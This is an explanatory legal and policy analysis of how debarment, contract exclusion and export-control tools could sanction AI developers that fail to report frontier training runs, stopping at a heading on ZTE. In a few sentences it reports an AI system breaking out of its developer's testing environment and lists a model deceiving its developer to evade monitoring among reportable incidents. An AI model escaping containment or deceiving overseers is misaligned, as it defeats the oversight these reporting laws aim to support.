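# Debarment, Procurement Exclusion and Loss of Export Privileges as Sanctions for Failing to Report Frontier AI Training

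## What must AI developers report, and what happens if they do not?

Frontier AI reporting rules require companies that build the largest AI models to tell a government, or the public, what they are building and what has gone wrong with it. California and New York have enacted such rules, the Illinois legislature has passed a bill, and a federal bill has been before Congress since July 2026. A company that breaks one of these rules normally faces a fine. Governments can also put pressure on a company in other ways, because they buy its products, decide what it may export and sometimes give it time on their computers. A consequence of a violation other than a fine is called a collateral sanction.

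Training a model means running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Engineers measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and US lawmakers have mostly settled on 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion) as the legal threshold for a frontier training run. A hypothetical data centre performing 10^20 operations a second would reach that threshold in about eleven and a half days. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the pending federal bill, the count also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can cross the threshold after the original run has ended.

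The computing threshold is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are what lawmakers worry about. A developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts, but nobody can be sure of a model's abilities until it has been trained and tested. That makes computing power a practical trigger for early notice. However, a very efficient model can stay under the threshold and still be dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so only Congress could close that gap.

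Events in 2026 have given governments more concrete reasons to want to know early. In April, Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented cyber capabilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift afterwards among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI. In July, a press release from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, carried a statement about an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, and argued that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". An escape like that can happen before a model goes on sale, when outsiders may not know that the model exists.

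A duty to report is much lighter than a licensing requirement, because a company can go ahead without waiting for permission and breaks the rule only if it fails to report. Some proposals lean towards licensing. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models for government testing before release. An earlier U.S. Senate bill, S. 5616, would have set up an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing infrastructure.

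An official who issues licences can impose a heavy sanction by refusing one. Under a rule that only requires reports, there is no licence to refuse, so the law has to give developers another reason to file.

### The 2023 order and its revocation

The federal government once asked for notice of training itself. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, models using more than 10^26 operations. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed a rule that would have required the reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order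 in January 2025, before BIS finalised the rule.

The current federal system is voluntary, so a developer that declines to take part breaks no law. An executive order of June 2026 set up a framework under which certain developers may share models with the government before public release for national security and cybersecurity assessment, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of state and federal measures from the same month.

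### The state laws

Binding duties therefore come from the states. A budget bill would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove that provision.

California's SB 53 has three main requirements. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or substantially change an old one. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that they must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. The framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights, which is the closest the law comes to oversight of a model before launch.

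New York's RAISE Act follows the same plan but cuts the incident deadline to 72 hours. It also requires large developers to file their ownership and business details with a state agency and keep them up to date. Illinois's SB 315 would impose the same deadline and filing requirement, and would add independent audits. It was still awaiting signature when the Future of Privacy Forum published its comparison.

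The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, a mid-2026 overview, calls the penalties in the US laws small and notes that their enforcement is untested. It adds that ordinary liability law would separately cover damages for an actual disaster. But liability gives a company little reason to report a training run in which nothing goes wrong.

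None of the duties in the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison requires a developer to give notice that a training run has begun. New York's ownership filings identify large frontier developers and their owners, and California's transparency reports describe models that are already finished.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft they had released earlier that year. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists duties for the Under Secretary that would include writing the rules, receiving incident reports and registrations, and licensing the organisations that check developers' work.

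The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier adds duties to those of the tier below. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that roughly five companies are in this top tier.

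| Duty | Who owes it | When | Civil penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer | On or before release of a new or substantially modified model | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Critical safety incident report | Every frontier developer | Within 72 hours; within 24 hours, to law enforcement, if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
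| Published risk framework, with outside audit | Large developers | Framework reviewed and audit repeated every year | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Summary of risks from internal use of models | Large developers | Normally every three months | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Registration (a "disclosure statement") | Large developers | On file while they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model; renewed every year | $10,000 per day |
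| Assessment by a licensed outside verifier | Very large developers | Reports at least every six months | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

Critical safety incidents include the theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish under the transparency rules, but they must send the Under Secretary the full version.

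Under the bill, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a registration statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but need not identify any model, amount of computing or training start date. Registration differs from a licence in that the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to reject a properly completed statement. From a first registration, the government would learn that a company has begun at least one frontier run, possibly some months late, since a newly qualifying developer has 90 days to file. Later runs would require no new statement unless the ownership or contact details had changed.

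The other duties apply later in a model's life or only when something goes wrong. A transparency report is due at release, and the quarterly summaries cover models that the developer is already using internally. But the Under Secretary would probably hear of major training runs by the very large developers, because their verifiers would have access to records, staff and systems, would assess development as well as release, and would report directly to the Under Secretary.

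Smaller developers could go longer without reporting. The earlier draft exempted any company with $50 million or less in revenue. The FRONTIER Act instead applies the basic duties to every developer from the day it crosses the computing threshold, a change that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* welcomes. But a developer must have both high revenue and high spending to fall into the larger tiers. A well-funded laboratory that sells almost nothing would not have to register, publish a framework or send quarterly summaries, however much it spent. If it trained a frontier model, kept it in-house and had no incident, it would not have to report anything.

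This fits poorly with the bill's strongest power. If the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development as well as its release. To use that power during training, the Secretary would first have to know about the training. The verifiers are meant to solve this for the biggest companies, since they must refer an imminent risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. For everyone else, the bill relies on incident reports, which members of the public may also submit. The earlier draft protected employees who reported violations of AI law, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced has no such provision.

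### The penalties in the bill

Each day that a violation of the ordinary reporting duties continues counts as a new violation, so a developer that withheld one required report for a year could owe up to $365 million. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports, would bring the case and could also seek an injunction ordering the developer to comply.

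The penalty for not registering is far lighter, at $10,000 a day. A company that operated for a year without a statement would owe $3.65 million, a trivial sum given that the duty applies only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI. The same penalty covers false information in a statement and late payment of the fee.

The drafting leaves some doubt about whether this is the maximum fine. The registration requirement is in section 4, and the general penalty of $1 million a day applies to a developer that "violates this section". A prosecutor could argue for the larger figure, although courts usually prefer a specific penalty to a general one. Since the bill forbids development without a current statement, an injunction enforcing section 4 might also halt work on a model until the company filed. For a developer racing competitors, a stoppage of even a few weeks would probably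 hurt more than the daily fine.

Section 5, on outside verification, has its own penalty clause, which applies only to very large developers. The maximum is also $1 million per violation per day, and the clause covers developers that fail to hire a verifier, deny it access, or make a material misstatement in their response to its findings.

The largest financial penalties are for breaching emergency orders. A breach could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who breached an order wilfully could face a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation and up to ten years in prison. Failing to report is not in itself a ground for issuing an emergency order, so a company that did not report a training run with no apparent danger would face only the smaller penalties.

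### Where the bill stands

By early December 2026 the FRONTIER Act had not become law, and its prospects in this Congress were poor. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, with no further action as of early September. In August one of its cosponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, was pressing for a September markup, where a committee amends and votes on a bill. He also wanted new language on containing AI systems after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

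AI legislation in general made little progress in September. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that the president still opposed regulation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

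Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, reported at the end of November that the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee had said in September that the bill would no longer advance. The claim deserves some caution because it comes from a small news site, though it fits the rest of the record. Faisal also reports that Obernolte and Trahan have released a revised outline, with third-party evaluations for developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue and corrective orders where serious risks go unaddressed. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House and Senate that Democrats are due to control.

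### Sanctions other than fines

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, relies on civil fines and injunctions, with criminal penalties for wilful breaches of emergency orders. None of its nine sections bars a company that fails to report from federal contracts, takes away its permission to export, or cuts off its access to government computers. One clause might even hinder such sanctions, because it makes the emergency order the exclusive federal means of restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. For now, a government that wanted to impose these sanctions on a developer for failing to report would have to use powers that Congress wrote for other purposes.

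There are three such sanctions. The government can exclude a company from federal contracts through debarment (a formal ban on new contracts for a fixed time, usually up to three years), a temporary suspension, a statutory condition, or a decision to keep the company's products out of government systems on security grounds. It can refuse or withdraw permission to export, which for an AI developer may mean chips for its data centres abroad or the weights of its own models. It can also deny access to publicly funded computing, such as the supercomputers at national laboratories, which matters only to developers that use it.

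## How does a company lose the right to federal contracts?

Companies can compete for federal contracts but have no right to receive one. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common purchasing rulebook for executive agencies, allows them to award contracts only to "responsible" companies. An official who doubts a company's honesty or reliability can exclude it from contracting across the executive branch through debarment or suspension. A company can also lose work if a statute disqualifies it, a single contracting officer rejects its bid, it breaks a promise in a bid or contract, or security officials distrust its products.

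To compare these routes, suppose a developer has a contract to supply a chatbot to a federal department, which may order up to $40 million of services over several years. The developer counts as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. It trains a new model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the usual threshold, and files nothing. No current federal law requires it to report the run, so an agency would struggle to call it irresponsible for staying silent. The example therefore assumes that Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act's registration requirement and that the developer has ignored it.

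### The current text

Subpart 9.4 of the FAR contains the rules on suspension and debarment. It currently exists in two versions because the FAR Council, the interagency body that maintains the regulation, is rewriting all of it. On 21 August 2025, the council posted new Part 9 text for agencies to use before the formal rulemaking (*FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text*, 2025). Nearly all agencies have adopted the rewritten texts, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

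The formal stage began in June 2026, when OMB (2026), the White House budget office, announced the first of three batches of proposed rules. Part 9 followed in the second batch on 18 September. Comments closed on 19 October, and the council has not said when it will issue a final rule, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The final version may contain unexpected changes, since the proposals have gone farther than the text agencies already use, according to *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), another Wiley page.

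The older version, *Subpart 9.4*, remains the codified regulation. The two versions have nearly the same procedures, and what follows applies to both unless otherwise noted.

### Protection, not punishment

Agencies may suspend or debar a company only to protect the government, "not for purposes of punishment". They must decide whether the company is presently responsible, meaning that the government can trust it now to deal honestly and do the work. Past misconduct is evidence on that question. A company may stay eligible despite a bad record if it has replaced the managers involved and repaired its controls, and may lose eligibility over a smaller offence if it shows no sign of changing.

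Subpart 9.4 does not define "present responsibility". When regulators amended it in January 2025, they answered a commenter's request for a definition by pointing to an earlier OMB notice (Federal Register, 2025). In practice, the term's meaning comes from seventeen factors that the deciding official should consider. They include whether the company reported the problem itself, whether it cooperated with investigators, whether it has paid what it owes, how widespread the wrongdoing was and whether management accepts that it was serious.

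Because debarment cannot be used as punishment, timing matters a great deal when a developer misses an AI report. If the developer is still refusing to register, the refusal is evidence of its present attitude to the law, and an official can reasonably argue that the government needs protection. If it registers the day after receiving a warning, pays the fine and puts someone in charge of future filings, most of that argument disappears. Debarment could therefore push a company to file, but it is poorly suited to penalising one for filing late. An official who said publicly that the aim was to make an example of the developer would also give it a good argument in court.

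### How debarment proceeds

The process normally starts with a referral. A contracting officer at the department who learned of the unregistered run would send the matter to the agency's suspending and debarring official, who has wide discretion and need not act even if there are grounds to. If several agencies have an interest, an interagency committee decides which one leads.

The official may first send a pre-notice letter, which raises the concern without excluding the company. The official starts formal proceedings by issuing a notice of proposed debarment, which gives the reasons and the cause for debarment. The exclusion starts with this notice, before the company can answer it. The rule *Federal Acquisition Regulation Improving Consistency Between Procurement and Nonprocurement* (Federal Register, January 2025) kept that immediate effect and offered the pre-notice letter as the alternative.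 Within three business days of the notice, the agency must enter the company in the System for Award Management, a public database that contracting officers check before every award.

The developer then has 30 days to respond in person, in writing or through a lawyer. It must identify specific facts that contradict the notice, since a general denial is not enough. If it raises a genuine dispute about an important fact, and the case does not rest on a court judgment, the agency must let it present witnesses and confront the agency's witnesses. The agency must prove the cause for debarment by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. If it does, the developer must show that it is presently responsible and that debarment is unnecessary. If the facts are not in dispute, the official should normally decide within 45 days after the record closes.

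In the example there might be little to dispute, because the Commerce Department either has a registration statement on file or does not. The developer could contest how much computing power the run used, or whether it met the revenue and spending tests. Otherwise the argument would be about the developer's character.

Suspension is quicker than debarment and needs less proof. The official must have "adequate evidence" of a cause and must conclude that the government needs immediate protection while an investigation or legal case continues. An indictment is adequate evidence, and so is an official finding of fact or law by a federal, state or local body. A suspension usually ends after twelve months if no legal proceedings have begun, or after eighteen if the Justice Department asks for more time.

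Many cases can end without either sanction if the company and the official sign an administrative agreement, under which the company accepts conditions and stays eligible for contracts. This would probably be the most useful result for a missed AI report. The developer might agree to register, report new training runs on a schedule and pay for an outside monitor.

A debarment should match the seriousness of its cause and should generally last no more than three years, counting any suspension that came before it. The official can extend it, but not solely on the facts that led to the original decision, though continued refusal to register would arguably be a new fact. The official can also shorten a debarment if the company changes owners or removes the cause, so registering late would give the developer grounds to ask for an early end.

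### How far the exclusion reaches

A proposed or final debarment applies throughout the executive branch. Under a parallel set of rules, it also applies to grants, loans, cooperative agreements and other federal assistance. By default it covers every division of the company, but the debarring official can limit it to particular units or products.

The official can extend debarment to affiliates, meaning companies under common control, only by naming them and giving them notice and a chance to respond. If the developer were a subsidiary of a large technology group, its parent could go on selling cloud services to the government unless the official included the parent too. If the developer were instead a division of the larger company, debarment would by default cover the whole company, which might make an official reluctant to act at all.

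Existing contracts do not end automatically. Agencies may let them run, but they need a written finding of compelling reasons to add work, exercise options or place orders above a contract's guaranteed minimum. Suppose the department had already ordered $15 million of the possible $40 million, well above the minimum it had promised to buy. The developer could finish that work but would lose the chance of the remaining $25 million.

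The rules on subcontracting leave a larger gap. A federal contractor normally may not sign a subcontract worth more than $45,000 with a debarred company, but commercially available off-the-shelf items are exempt. Because developers sell much the same models to everybody, a consulting firm working for the department might keep using the debarred developer's model, though lawyers could argue about whether access to a hosted model is an "item" or a service.

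Any agency head can also waive the exclusion for that agency by stating compelling reasons in writing. The Defense Department, for instance, could decide that it had no good substitute for the developer's model and keep buying it while other agencies stopped. A better model would make the waiver easier to justify.

### Does an unreported training run fit a listed cause?

No cause in Subpart 9.4 mentions AI or failure to file a regulatory report. An official would have to fit the missed registration into one of the existing causes, which are grouped by the proof they require.

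Some causes for debarment require a criminal conviction or a civil judgment. They cover contract fraud, bid-rigging, bribery, tax evasion, false statements and similar conduct, as well as other offences that show a company to be dishonest in business and bear seriously and directly on whether the government can trust it now. If the Attorney General won a civil judgment against the developer for not registering, the official could argue that ignoring a safety law is such an offence. The developer would answer that "offence" refers to crimes and frauds, and that failing to file a form is neither. Its argument would be the stronger one if the lapse was an oversight, but much weaker if internal emails showed managers deciding to keep the training run secret.

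Oddly, a company that files nothing fits no named cause on this list, but a company that registers with false information does once it has a judgment against it for making false statements.

Other causes require only a preponderance of the evidence, not a court finding. They include serious breaches of a government contract, unpaid federal taxes and false "Made in America" labels. Another effectively punishes silence by covering companies whose leaders knowingly fail to tell the government about credible evidence of certain federal crimes, false claims or significant overpayments connected with a contract. Training a model for the commercial market does not fall under any of these causes. Still, the disclosure cause is a useful precedent because regulators have already accepted that withholding information can make a company unfit to be a supplier.

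The final catch-all allows debarment for "any other cause of so serious or compelling a nature" that it affects a contractor's present responsibility. It requires no court judgment and can also support a suspension. The Congressional Research Service (2012) found only one explicit overlap between the statutory causes for debarment and those in the FAR, involving the Drug-Free Workplace Act, but saw potential for more overlap under the catch-all provisions.

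The catch-all cause for debarment might cover a failure to report a training run because an agency buying a chatbot relies on the developer to disclose its faults. A company that hides a major training run from one part of the government may hide a dangerous flaw from another. However, the named causes mostly involve dishonesty or bad performance towards the government as a customer. Congress would also have set a modest penalty for not registering and said nothing about contracts, so a court might question whether the same lapse was serious enough to end a company's federal business. An inadvertent lapse would probably not qualify. A deliberate refusal that continued after a warning plausibly would, though an official who debarred the company for it would be taking a legal risk.

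Regulators could remove much of that risk by making failure to report AI training a cause for debarment. The rewritten Part 9, *FAR Overhaul*, permits debarment for failing to comply with a contract clause on discrimination through diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, a cause missing from the codified version in effect since March 2026. The FAR Council could likewise create a contract clause on AI reporting and add non-compliance with it to the list of causes. It could do this without Congress, but it would need to show a court that AI reporting is closely enough related to federal purchasing.

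### Disqualification by statute

Congress can pass a statute that makes any company meeting a stated condition ineligible for federal contracts, without a decision by a debarring official. Under the FAR, these companies appear in the same database as debarred ones, but the statute sets the terms of the exclusion, including how long it lasts and whether it covers subcontracts.

Existing laws that cut companies or universities off from federal contracts vary a lot. Recurring provisions in spending laws bar agencies from contracting with companies that have moved their legal home abroad through certain mergers (inverted domestic corporations), although waivers are available. An arms control law bars agencies from signing, renewing or extending contracts with companies involved in treaty violations. Another law requires the agencies it covers to terminate existing contracts with universities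 that keep military recruiters or officer training off campus, which is harsher than debarment. But it exempts small contracts and purchases of commercial products and services. An AI reporting law with the same exemption would miss most chatbot contracts.

For the developer in the example, this route would be the simplest. If the FRONTIER Act barred agencies from buying from large developers that lack a current registration, the department would have to stop awarding the developer new work. Nobody would need to judge the developer's integrity, and it would become eligible again once it filed. The FAR's ban on punitive debarment would not apply, because it limits agencies and not Congress. But the Constitution forbids laws that single out a named company for punishment. In other fields, Congress has already made contracts depend on filing reports, and a later section covers the results.

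### Rejection of a single bid

Before each award, the contracting officer must decide that the winning bidder is responsible. Among other things, the bidder needs a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics and must be eligible under all applicable laws. *FAR Overhaul* instructs the officer: "Without a clear indication of responsibility, make a determination of nonresponsibility."

Suppose the developer bid for a second contract, worth $10 million, at another agency. The officer there could cite the unregistered run and reject the bid with far less procedure than a debarment requires. But the decision would cover only that contract, and another officer at the same agency could reach the opposite conclusion the same week.

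The contracting officer might not know about the unreported training run. The government's database on contractor integrity covers court and administrative proceedings connected with federal contracts and grants, so it would not normally include a fine for breaking an AI law. Officers may also consult news reports and other sources, but few have time to investigate a bidder's training runs. Once an officer rejects a large bid on integrity grounds, the rejection goes into the database and generally becomes public after fourteen days, and other officers may then reject the developer too. If agencies kept turning the developer away for the same reason but never started formal proceedings, it could sue, claiming that they had in effect debarred it without giving it a chance to respond.

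### Certifications and false claims

Bidders on all but smaller contracts must answer questions about their legal record. The standard certification covers matters such as indictments, convictions, civil judgments and unpaid taxes. Disclosing a problem does not automatically disqualify the bidder, but the contracting officer must ask for more information and, for the matters just named, alert the debarring official. None of the questions is about AI, so the developer could complete the form truthfully without mentioning its training run.

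The government could add a question on whether the bidder has filed every report required under federal AI law. The FAR Council can add a certification only if a statute requires it or the head of federal procurement policy approves a written justification. Some existing certifications are stricter than the standard one. For contracts that may exceed $7 million, certain agencies cannot make an award unless the bidder certifies that its federal taxes are in order. A false certification about arms control violations is itself a cause for debarment, with a minimum exclusion of two years.

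Faced with such a question, the developer would have to register, admit it had not, or lie. If it left the question blank, the officer would give it a chance to answer and could find it nonresponsible if it still did not. Lying would expose it to the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly seek government money on false pretences. Knowledge includes reckless disregard of the truth, so the developer could not protect itself by keeping its contracts team ignorant of what its researchers were training. The government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim, and employees who know about the lie can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money.

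If a court treated the full $40 million as a loss, the developer could owe as much as $120 million, about 33 times what a year without registration would cost it at $10,000 a day. But the department would have received a working chatbot, so its real loss might be small. Under the Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar*, the falsehood must also have been material to the government's decision to pay. If the department learned about the missing registration and kept paying, the developer would have a strong defence.

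### A reporting duty in the contract

An agency can also write the duty to disclose into the contract itself. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchasing agreements that other agencies use, drafted such a clause for AI in 2026. The draft concerns AI that contractors supply to the government or use in their work for it, so in the example it would cover the chatbot but probably not a different model still in training for commercial customers. To cover the unreported run, the clause would need broader wording, such as a requirement to give notice whenever the contractor starts a training run above 10^26 operations for any purpose.

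With that wording, the developer's silence would be a breach of contract even if the FRONTIER Act never passed. The department could decline to extend the contract or, if the breach was serious enough, terminate it. Other agencies would also have reason to be cautious, because the FAR requires contracting officers to presume that a bidder with recent deficiencies in contract performance is not responsible, unless the causes were beyond its control or it has corrected them. A serious and wilful breach is also a listed cause for debarment, so the official would no longer need the catch-all. Invoices the developer submitted while hiding the breach might also raise problems under the False Claims Act.

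A contract clause binds only companies that accept it. A developer with no federal business would have no obligations under it, and one with a little could stop contracting with the government when its contract ended. An agency that wanted a particular model might also agree to drop the clause.

### Exclusion on security grounds

Unlike debarment, which depends on whether a company is fit to do business with, supply-chain exclusion addresses the danger that someone could use a product against the government. The main statutes are section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code, which gives the power to executive agencies generally for information technology, and section 3252 of title 10. Section 3252 gives a similar power to the Defense Department and the military departments for national security systems, such as those used in intelligence and command. Subpart 9.4 governs neither power, and it leaves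 a related set of government-wide supply-chain orders to another part of the FAR.

| | Debarment | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | 10 U.S.C. 3252 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground | The company is not presently responsible | Any person might sabotage or manipulate a product, or extract data through it | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system |
| Who decides | The agency's suspending and debarring official | The agency head, after advice from its chief acquisition and information officers | The Secretary of Defense or of a military department, after advice from senior acquisition, information and intelligence officials |
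| Company's chance to respond | 30 days, with the exclusion already in force | 30 days before the decision, except in urgent national security cases | None required by the statute |
| Reach | New contracts across the executive branch | A particular purchase, or a class of purchases, by that agency | Purchases for national security systems by that department |

Under both statutes, the agency head must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must notify Congress. Both statutes also allow an agency to order its contractors to leave a supplier out of their subcontracts. Such an order could keep an off-the-shelf model out of a consultant's work for the agency, which debarment might not do.

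Neither statute fits an unregistered training run well, because failing to register does not sabotage the department's chatbot or make sabotage more likely. The department would need other evidence, for example that the developer had concealed the run because a foreign intelligence service had access to the model's weights. Section 4713 would be somewhat easier to use, since the danger can come from "any person", including the developer, while section 3252 requires an adversary. An official who used either statute against a developer merely for registering late would risk a lawsuit. The litigation over the government's 2026 actions against Anthropic, which a later section covers, gives some idea of how courts would respond.

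## How does a company lose the right to export chips or models?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the Commerce Department its export control powers, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under the EAR, a company exports something when it ships chips to Dubai, when it emails a controlled design file abroad, or when one of its engineers in California explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The controls still apply after goods leave the country, so a Malaysian firm may need US permission to resell an American chip to a buyer in a neighbouring country.

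Most exports need no licence. Whether an export needs one depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use, and advanced AI chips need one for many destinations. BIS can therefore pressure a company by withholding a licence, or by requiring one for exports that previously needed none. In the most serious cases, it can ban the company from exporting at all.

| Tool | What triggers it | Whom it reaches | Could it follow a missed AI report? |
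| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing a licence | Officials judge a particular export too risky | Any applicant | Only if the company needs a licence and officials connect its silence to the risk |
| Revoking a licence or withdrawing an exception | A violation, or a new view of the risk | Licence holders, or everyone using the exception | As above |
| "Is informed" letter | BIS finds an unacceptable risk of a prohibited use or user | The company that receives it | Only if the silence is evidence of that risk |
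| Unverified List | BIS cannot check how a foreign company uses US goods | Foreign companies | Not for a US developer |
| Denial order | An export violation, an imminent one, or certain convictions | Any person or company, US or foreign | Only if the reporting duty is part of the export rules |

### Refusing and withdrawing permission

Suppose the FRONTIER Act has become law, and the developer from the earlier example has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and ignored the Act's registration duty. It now wants to put 20,000 advanced chips in a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, for which it needs a licence from BIS. BIS normally shares such applications with the State, Defense and Energy departments, and it can approve them, attach conditions or refuse.

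Reviewers are supposed to judge the export, above all the risk that the chips will end up serving a hostile military. Whether the developer registered a model at home has little bearing on that. An official could still argue that a company that hides a training run from the Commerce Department may also hide who is using its chips, just as a debarring official might argue that the company is an unreliable supplier. The argument would be easier to defend as one reason among several than as the only one.

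BIS also decides how hard licences are to get in general. Until January 2026, it presumed that it would deny licences to export advanced chips to China. A new rule replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Exporters must certify that there is enough supply in the United States, have a third party there test the chips, and check their customers and any remote access. The United States therefore already requires information in exchange for permission to export, though the information is about chips and their users, not AI training.

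A licence exception lets anyone who meets its terms make certain exports that would otherwise need a licence. *Protective administrative measures*, a section of the US government's online regulations (the eCFR), makes all licences and exceptions subject to revision, suspension or revocation. Withdrawing an exception usually affects every exporter that relies on it, so it is poorly suited to punishing one developer. Revoking a licence can target a single company, but only if that company has one.

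### The "is informed" letter

BIS can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export, even though the published rules require none. The requirement starts when the company receives the letter. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, a June 2026 analysis from the national security law site Just Security, describes a narrow pattern in which Commerce usually sends private letters to makers of chips or chip-making equipment about particular Chinese customers that may be involved in weapons programmes, and often follows them with a public rule.

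BIS can send the letter even if the company has done nothing wrong, but it must find an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a use or user that the regulations prohibit, such as a foreign military intelligence service. This standard makes the letter the fastest and most flexible of the export tools, and also the easiest to use beyond its intended purpose. For a missed AI report, BIS would have to explain how the company's failure to report raised the risk that its model or chips would reach such a user. It might have a plausible case if a developer refused to say where it kept a dangerous model's weights, but not if the developer had only forgotten to file a form.

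### The Unverified List

BIS officials visit foreign buyers to check that American goods are where they should be. BIS can put a buyer on the Unverified List if it cannot confirm that the buyer is legitimate and reliable, often because the local government has blocked the visit. Exporters then cannot use licence exceptions for that buyer, and must get a signed statement from it about the shipment before sending even goods that need no licence. Under a policy from October 2022, BIS can add a company to the Entity List if its government keeps preventing a check. Suppliers usually need a licence to export to a company on the Entity List, and are unlikely to get one.

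The Unverified List comes closer than any other export tool to penalising a lack of information, because BIS can add a party without proving misuse. A foreign laboratory that refused to account for its American chips could be listed. But the list covers only foreign parties, and BIS's rules also keep US persons off the Entity List. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that BIS had added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008 by the count of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

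### Denial orders and the missing legal hook

A denial order is the closest export equivalent of debarment, but it covers private business as well as government contracts. It can stop a company from taking part in exports and cut off its access to items subject to US controls. BIS publishes these orders in the Federal Register, and breaking one is itself an export violation, according to CustomsMobile's *Standard Terms of Orders Denying Export Privileges*, a copy of the standard wording. Suppliers could face penalties themselves, so they have a strong reason to stop dealing with the company.

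Unlike a letter, a denial order normally requires a violation. BIS can issue one as a sanction for breaking ECRA, the EAR or one of several other listed statutes, covering matters such as espionage, smuggling and illegal arms sales. It can also issue a renewable temporary order of up to 180 days as a protective measure when this is necessary to prevent an imminent violation, or a longer protective order after a criminal conviction for a listed offence.

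Failing to register under the FRONTIER Act fits none of these grounds. Breaching the reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024 would not have fit them either. That rule rested on the Defense Production Act and was not part of the EAR, so a developer could have broken it without committing an export violation. Training a model in Texas for American customers is not an export, and BIS would struggle to treat it as one.

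Congress could close the gap by adding AI reporting to the listed grounds. BIS could partly close it without Congress by putting a reporting duty into the export rules or a licence. A 2013 edition of BIS's regulations makes it a violation to withhold a report, or fail to keep a record, that the export rules, an order or a licence requires. ECRA's penalties section, officially published on GovInfo as *Penalties*, similarly prohibits refraining from conduct that the regulations or a licence require.

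With such a condition in place, a missed report would become an export violation and could lead to a fine, the loss of a licence or a denial order. BIS's *Penalties* gives the maximum administrative fine, as of January 2025, as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If the 20,000 chips cost $30,000 each, the shipment would be worth $600 million and the fine could reach $1.2 billion, compared with the FRONTIER Act's penalty of $3.65 million for a year without registration. Wilful violations are crimes, and individuals can face up to 20 years in prison.

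### ZTE, 2018

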